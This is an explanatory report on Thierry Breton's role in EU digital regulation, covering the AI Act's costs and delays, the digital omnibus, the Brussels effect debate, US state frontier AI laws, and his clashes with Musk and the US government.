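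The high-risk rules are a bigger problem for small companies, because they depend on what a product does and apply to start-ups too. The Commission expects compliance to cost €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026). A company with 20 such systems would pay €477,000 to €808,000. A manufacturer like Siemens could absorb that, but a young company selling recruitment software might have to hire one fewer engineer for each product. These figures are forecasts, because the high-risk duties do not begin until December 2027.

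### Capital, computing power and a divided market

Clegg himself said Europe had enough talent and attributed its weakness to a lack of capital and a fragmented market. Michael McNamara, the Irish MEP who steered the AI omnibus, named computing power, capital and energy as the barriers, according to IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center*.

Europe has much less AI computing power than the United States. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* that Europe has about 5% of the world's AI data centre capacity, while WIRED Greece's *Άλεξ Πετρόπουλος* (2026) gives the American share of AI computing power as 80%. Vestager and a group of economists and computer scientists now want Europe to reach 15% by 2030. The AI Act does not limit the construction of data centres, but regulation could still reduce the money available for them if investors expect lower profits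 in Europe.

Britain offers a rough comparison because it left the EU before the AI Act. In the opinion piece *Rejoining the EU would throttle Britain's AI industry*, Munchau (2026) reports that British AI companies raised €12.6 billion in the first half of 2026, more than those of the entire EU, and blames EU regulation. But Britain attracted more venture capital than any other European country long before the Act, and a few very large deals can dominate a half-year total. British companies that sell AI in the EU must also obey the Act, so they avoid its rules only in their home market.

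Britain is not bound by the Act, but it has not become a centre for training large models either. Clegg said in City AM's *UK is of 'marginal relevance'* that "no one in their right mind" would train one there, and that nobody did. If he is right, removing the Act's rules on models would not by itself bring such training to France or Germany.

### What the digital omnibus changed

Parliament approved the AI part of the digital omnibus in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release. The Council gave final approval on 29 June. Companies gained 16 more months to prepare for the rules on stand-alone high-risk systems and 12 more for those on AI inside regulated products. The signatories of the July 2025 letter had asked for two years. They also wanted a pause in the rules for general-purpose models, which they did not get.

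The law also reduced overlaps with other EU rules. According to the Council, the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission can instead set AI safety requirements for machinery under separate legislation. The Commission can also limit how the Act applies to products such as medical devices, toys and lifts where the laws covering those products already contain similar requirements. Companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized gained some of the exemptions that smaller firms had, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

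Some changes were less favourable to companies. Lawmakers cut the extra time for marking AI-generated content from six months to three. They also gave member states more time, until August 2027, to set up regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test AI under a regulator's supervision. Sandboxes are among the Act's main aids for start-ups, so start-ups will wait longer for part of the help that Breton had promised them.

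*Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission projects savings of €5 billion by 2029. That figure is for the whole package, which covers the GDPR, cookies and the Data Act as well as the AI Act, so it is weak evidence of what the AI Act costs.

The omnibus satisfied few people. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) because they mostly delayed its rules. Two European trade union officials, Ståhl and Romani, objected in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (2026) that the changes went too far. They described a forklift whose automatic brake fails to recognise a person, and warned that the new safeguards for such machines might not arrive until August 2028. Businesses told Politico that the EU's whole simplification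 campaign was too slow and too complicated (Stan, *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, 2026).

Critics can read the delay as an admission that the rules went too far. This is partly fair for the high-risk rules, since the EU postponed them before anyone had to comply. The criticism also applies most directly to Breton, because these rules come from his department's original proposal. Lawmakers left the duties on models, which Parliament had done most to add, almost unchanged. But the delay also reflects unfinished standards, which companies cannot build to whether or not the law is sound.

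Breton told the French deputies that he had never seen anyone reopen laws before even their first effects could be measured. He called the move more ideological than practical and mentioned press speculation that it was a concession, at a time of American pressure on EU digital laws. His objection about timing was fair for the AI Act, since in April 2026 the high-risk duties had not begun and the Commission could not yet fine a model developer. He did support some simplification, saying that the GDPR was "very heavy" to apply and that he would welcome an omnibus to make it easier to use.

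## His influence abroad and the dispute with the United States

On the night of the AI Act deal in December 2023, Breton said that the first to establish rules has an advantage in setting the global standard. Three years later, the evidence for this claim is limited. South Korea has borrowed some of the Act's language, and American states have passed similar laws on powerful AI models but drew mostly on American sources. Breton is better known abroad for the DSA, and the United States barred him from entry over it.

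The ambition to set a world standard predated Breton's term. In 2019, von der Leyen and Angela Merkel, then German chancellor, had both called for an AI equivalent of the GDPR (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*).

### How EU rules spread

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 and described two ways EU rules spread abroad. In the first, a company that has to change its product for the EU sells the changed version everywhere, because separate versions would cost more. In the second, other governments copy the EU's law. The GDPR spread in both ways. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) notes that Apple and Google adopted its standards worldwide and that it inspired privacy laws in California and Brazil.

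According to Siegmann and Anderljung, the first mechanism works only if the EU market is too valuable to leave and the EU's rules are stricter than those elsewhere and can be enforced. Customers must also keep buying if the product becomes more expensive or worse, and separate versions must be expensive to maintain. The cost of separate versions varies a great deal within AI. A developer that has to change how it trains a model would need to maintain two models, but it can show a notice such as "you are talking to a chatbot" only to Europeans.

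Siegmann and Anderljung therefore expected companies to apply the EU's rules abroad for products such as medical devices and software that manages workers, and possibly for foundation models, which the draft law did not yet cover. They expected the transparency rules to have little effect abroad. They thought smaller countries that trade heavily with the EU were the most likely to copy its rules, and considered copying plausible in California and much less likely in Washington. They also warned that it is hard to tell whether a government has copied the EU or responded to the same need.

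The think tank Brookings was more sceptical that year in *The EU AI Act will have global impact, but a limited Brussels Effect*. Crum proposes a different model, in which regulators facing an uncertain technology watch one another and adopt what seems to work, so the EU learns from others as well as teaching them.

### Which governments copied the AI Act?

South Korea is arguably the best example of a country that followed the EU. Its AI Basic Act passed in December 2024 and took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. In *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, the lawyer Andrew Eichen describes it as following the EU's law and one in Colorado. The act sets transparency duties for generative AI and safety duties for frontier models. But the Korean news agency AJP reported that South Korea's approach "diverges sharply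 from Brussels".

The laws differ mainly in enforcement. In *Burying the Brussels Effect*, Anda Bologa of the Center for European Policy Analysis explains that Korean developers of "high-impact" systems file a risk review with the science ministry and need no outside audit. The highest fine is 30 million won, or about €21,000. The EU's highest fixed fine, €35 million, is more than 1,600 times as large. Korea thus borrowed risk-based regulation but left out the tough penalties that Breton had said set the Act apart.

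Bologa found few other imitators. Peru passed laws that echo the Act, though analysts doubt that it can enforce them. Brazil's Senate approved a bill with similar risk categories in late 2024, after industry weakened some of its provisions. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025. Britain, Japan, Singapore and Switzerland chose lighter approaches, while Norway is adopting the Act because of its close legal ties to the EU. Bologa gives three reasons for the lack of interest, none of which concerns Breton personally: the Act's complexity, its early timing and the cost of compliance before a product goes on sale.

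In September 2025 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed S.B. 53, which requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law appears to support the 2022 forecast, but an analysis by the California State Assembly traces it to events within the state. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and then convened a group of experts, and S.B. 53 was meant to carry out their recommendations.

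New York modelled the final version of its RAISE Act closely on California's frontier AI law, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The act will apply from 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* (2026).

The most detailed comparison is CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, by Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the AI Act as an adviser in the European Parliament. She found that the state laws and the EU's code of practice all require developers to write a safety framework, assess risks, reduce them and publish at least part of the framework, though the requirements differ considerably in detail.

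| | EU law and code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10^25 operations of training compute, or designation by the Commission | 10^26 operations and annual revenue of $500 million | Same as California |
| Risks covered | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation, fundamental rights | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, serious crimes, loss of control | Same as California |
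| Outside evaluators | Normally required under the code | Developer discloses whether it used them | Same as California |
| Incident reports | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

Caroli cites May 2026 estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI that three models exceeded the American threshold of 10^26 operations and about fifteen lay between it and the lower EU threshold. The EU's top tier would therefore cover about six times as many of these models as the two states' compute threshold.

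Caroli concludes that the convergence is probably not a Brussels effect. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 had already used the 10^26 threshold that most of the state bills adopted, and it became a benchmark for the EU's negotiators. The Spanish presidency's draft of the following month contained the same number, so on this point the United States probably influenced the EU.

She describes the process as "coevolution", in which the same companies, campaigners and researchers took part on both sides of the Atlantic. Bengio publicly supported California's vetoed bill before he chaired a group that drafted the EU's code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice-chair for the code and co-wrote the report behind S.B. 53. EU ideas may well have reached California through such people, but they worked on the code after Breton had left. Illinois has since approved a bill that requires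 outside audits, which the AI Act does not require.

### Do companies apply the EU's rules elsewhere?

The Thomson Reuters Foundation examined disclosures from 2,973 companies and found that 47% of those citing the AI Act had their headquarters outside the EU. It called this evidence of a Brussels effect, according to Hajdari, in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*. The share sounds large, but only 13% of the companies had any formal AI governance framework, and 53% of that group cited the Act. The number of non-EU companies was therefore about

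2,973 × 0.13 × 0.53 × 0.47 ≈ 96

or roughly 3% of the sample. American companies made up 35% of them, or about 34.

Hajdari writes that these companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but she also explains that it binds foreign companies whose AI people use in the EU. Many of the 96 may therefore be obeying EU law because they do business there. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* distinguishes this direct legal reach from imitation abroad. A company that cites the Act also does not necessarily treat customers outside the EU any differently.

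Companies often apply EU rules only in Europe when they can, as they have with privacy law. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), a study of web tracking, compared 525 popular websites as they appeared from different countries. It found that 28% showed cookie banners everywhere, while many others showed them mainly to visitors in the EU. Similarly, *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion piece in The Brussels Times, reports that some American companies redesigned only their European services to comply with the DSA. Its writer expects the AI Act to have more influence abroad because running separate systems of AI governance may be too complex and risky.

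Breton told the French deputies in April 2026 that he had argued strongly for marking AI-generated content. Anthropic has since announced that future Claude models will put an invisible watermark in their text to comply with the AI Act, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026). If the company marks text for users worldwide, this will be an example of Bradford's first mechanism. Even then, EU law may not be its only reason, since a data protection specialist told Axios that watermarks can also help a company defend itself in court.

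Safety testing should spread more easily, because a developer usually tests a model before releasing it in many countries. If the code leads a company to find and fix a dangerous capability, Americans benefit too. But at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, more than a year before the code appeared, leading developers promised to publish safety frameworks. Caroli cites Oxford researchers who found that the code closely matches what companies were already doing. The companies' worldwide use of such measures is therefore weak evidence of EU influence, though the EU's fines may make the measures harder to abandon.

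Breton told the deputies that a very senior US State Department official had visited him in August 2024, near the end of the Biden administration, to thank him for his work on the digital world. By his account, when he objected that Washington had not helped him, she replied, "Yes, but we were wrong." She said that the United States was too divided to pass similar laws, and that Americans would benefit indirectly once the technology giants had to comply in Europe.

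Breton is the only known source for this conversation. He described it under oath and said that an aide and the American ambassador were present, but he did not name the official. If his account is accurate, it shows that one official hoped for a Brussels effect, but not that the effect occurred.

### Washington's opposition and Virkkunen's reply

The forecast that the US federal government was unlikely to copy the EU has held up well. In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds from states with "onerous" ones. The White House briefly considered mandatory checks after Anthropic's Mythos model reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities in April 2026. In June it settled for a voluntary scheme in which companies give the government early access to their models, according to CSIS.

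On 1 September 2026 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, launched the "Carolina Principles" at a meeting of G20 ministers in North Carolina. They urge governments not to create new AI rules or regulators. Virkkunen, Breton's successor in digital policy, argued at the same meeting that the United States was reaching similar protections anyway. She told Axios that Europe regulates in advance while American protections often come from court cases, and she also cited hundreds of state rules (Stan (2026), in *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*).

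Recent events partly support her. In an August 2026 settlement with 51 attorneys general, Meta agreed to block teenagers from Instagram and Facebook overnight and limit them to two hours a day. But that case concerned social media, and it came after years of alleged harm. Lawsuits are a poor substitute for testing when the danger is a biological weapon or a major cyberattack, because a court can award damages only after the attack. The state laws on frontier models are closer to the EU's approach, although they cover fewer models.

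Her argument also gives little support to Breton's claim about moving first. If American courts and legislatures adopt the same protections independently, the EU may have been right about the problem without having set the standard.

### The letter to Musk

American hostility to Breton has centred on the DSA. On 12 August 2024, hours before Musk was due to interview Trump live on X, Breton published a letter to Musk. He reminded Musk of X's duty to limit the spread of harmful content and pointed out that people in the EU could watch the interview. He mentioned the Commission's open proceedings against X and warned that he would use all available tools to protect EU citizens.

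The next day, a Commission spokeswoman said that Breton had not agreed the timing or wording with von der Leyen or the other commissioners. X's chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, accused him of stretching a European law to cover political activity in the United States.

Musk could reasonably read the letter as pressure over political speech, whatever Breton intended, because Breton was in charge of an open investigation into X and sent the warning just before Musk's interview with a presidential candidate. The letter did not order X to remove anything, however, and the DSA does apply to American content that reaches European users.

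After Breton resigned, the American technology blog Techdirt published *EU's Top Censor Out Of A Job*, which made the broader charge that he had repeatedly treated the DSA as a power to demand the removal of particular content. According to the blog, this annoyed colleagues who insisted that the DSA was not a censorship law. This is a criticism of Breton's reading of the law more than of the law itself. The blog also blamed him for "leading the charge" to hamper AI tools and for adapting an outdated bill to generative AI. This second criticism is weaker, because Parliament did most to add the rules on AI models.

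European rights groups had raised a similar concern a year earlier. During riots in France in the summer of 2023, Breton said in a radio interview that the EU could ban platforms that did not immediately remove hateful content and calls for revolt. More than 60 organisations, including Access Now and EDRi, asked him to clarify, fearing that his words would help governments elsewhere justify shutting down social media.

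The law is narrower than his remarks suggested. Only a judge can suspend a service, and only temporarily and as a last resort, when a serious breach continues and involves a crime that threatens people's lives or safety. Breton described the power more carefully to the French deputies in 2026, saying that the Commission could go to a judge if a platform did not correct its failings.

### The US entry ban

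On 23 December 2025 the US State Department barred Breton from entering the country, along with four people from European groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused them of organised efforts to make American platforms punish views they opposed. Sarah Rogers, an under secretary of state, called Breton a "mastermind" of the DSA and cited his letter to Musk. The stated grounds concerned speech on platforms, not the regulation of AI models.

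Breton asked on X whether McCarthy's witch hunt was back, referring to the American campaign against suspected communists in the 1950s. He also said that 90% of the European Parliament had voted for the DSA. The vote in July 2022 was 539 to 54, with 30 abstentions, so his figure is right if abstentions are left out. Macron condemned the ban as "intimidation and coercion" aimed at Europe's digital sovereignty. The Commission also condemned it, asked Washington for an explanation and said it would respond quickly if necessary to defend its right to make its own rules.

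These replies make a strong case for the DSA's democratic legitimacy, since Breton could not have adopted it alone. But they do not address the complaint about his letter to Musk, which was his own act and which the Commission had disowned.

The ban came 18 days after the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. Breton noted the timing at the hearing but did not claim the fine had caused the ban. He said senior American officials had openly linked the EU's digital laws to tariffs. He also suggested that the State Department official's thanks had probably made his situation worse, but offered no evidence.

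### The case for a visible enforcer

Breton's main defence is that only serious penalties influence companies of this size. He called the fine on X derisory for companies worth hundreds of billions and pointed to the DSA's ceiling of 6% of worldwide turnover. For a company with €100 billion in turnover, that would be €6 billion, or 50 times the fine on X. The comparison is less relevant to X, which is much smaller than Google or Meta. Breton also said he had fought for temporary closures despite opposition from several colleagues, because companies that earn 30% to 50% of their revenue in Europe would fear losing access to it.

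Breton described his public role as helping companies avoid fines as well as threatening to impose them. He had visited company heads in the United States and Asia, offered them trial inspections and sent his staff to explain problems before punishing anyone. He recalled that Musk answered "Sounds good" when Breton explained the DSA to him on video in 2022. He said the companies cooperated until Trump returned to office in January 2025.

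Éric Bothorel, a deputy from Macron's party, supported Breton at the hearing. He described Breton's laws as a middle way between the American "far west" and the total control of Russia or China, and complained that Europe now trembled when it had to use its power to impose penalties.

One case from Breton's term supports this defence. In April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos. TikTok suspended the rewards within days and in August promised to withdraw them from the EU permanently. But the case against X, in which Breton was far more outspoken, took two years to produce a fine, which the Commission imposed under Virkkunen. Breton blamed such delays partly on the DSA's lack of a deadline for investigations, and he wanted lawmakers to add one.

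### Did his style damage the AI rules?

Breton's style probably harmed the DSA's standing in the United States. The Musk letter gave American officials a concrete example to cite when alleging censorship. It also led the Commission to disown one of its members during an investigation. Some of this hostility may have spread to the AI Act, since critics such as Techdirt and Levels attacked both laws together when he resigned.

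There is little sign that the dispute changed how companies or governments treated the AI rules. Most of the leading American developers signed the code of practice, and even Musk's xAI accepted its safety chapter despite the dispute over X. The Trump administration also opposes AI laws in California and other states, where Breton had no role, so it would probably have opposed the EU's rules under a less outspoken commissioner.
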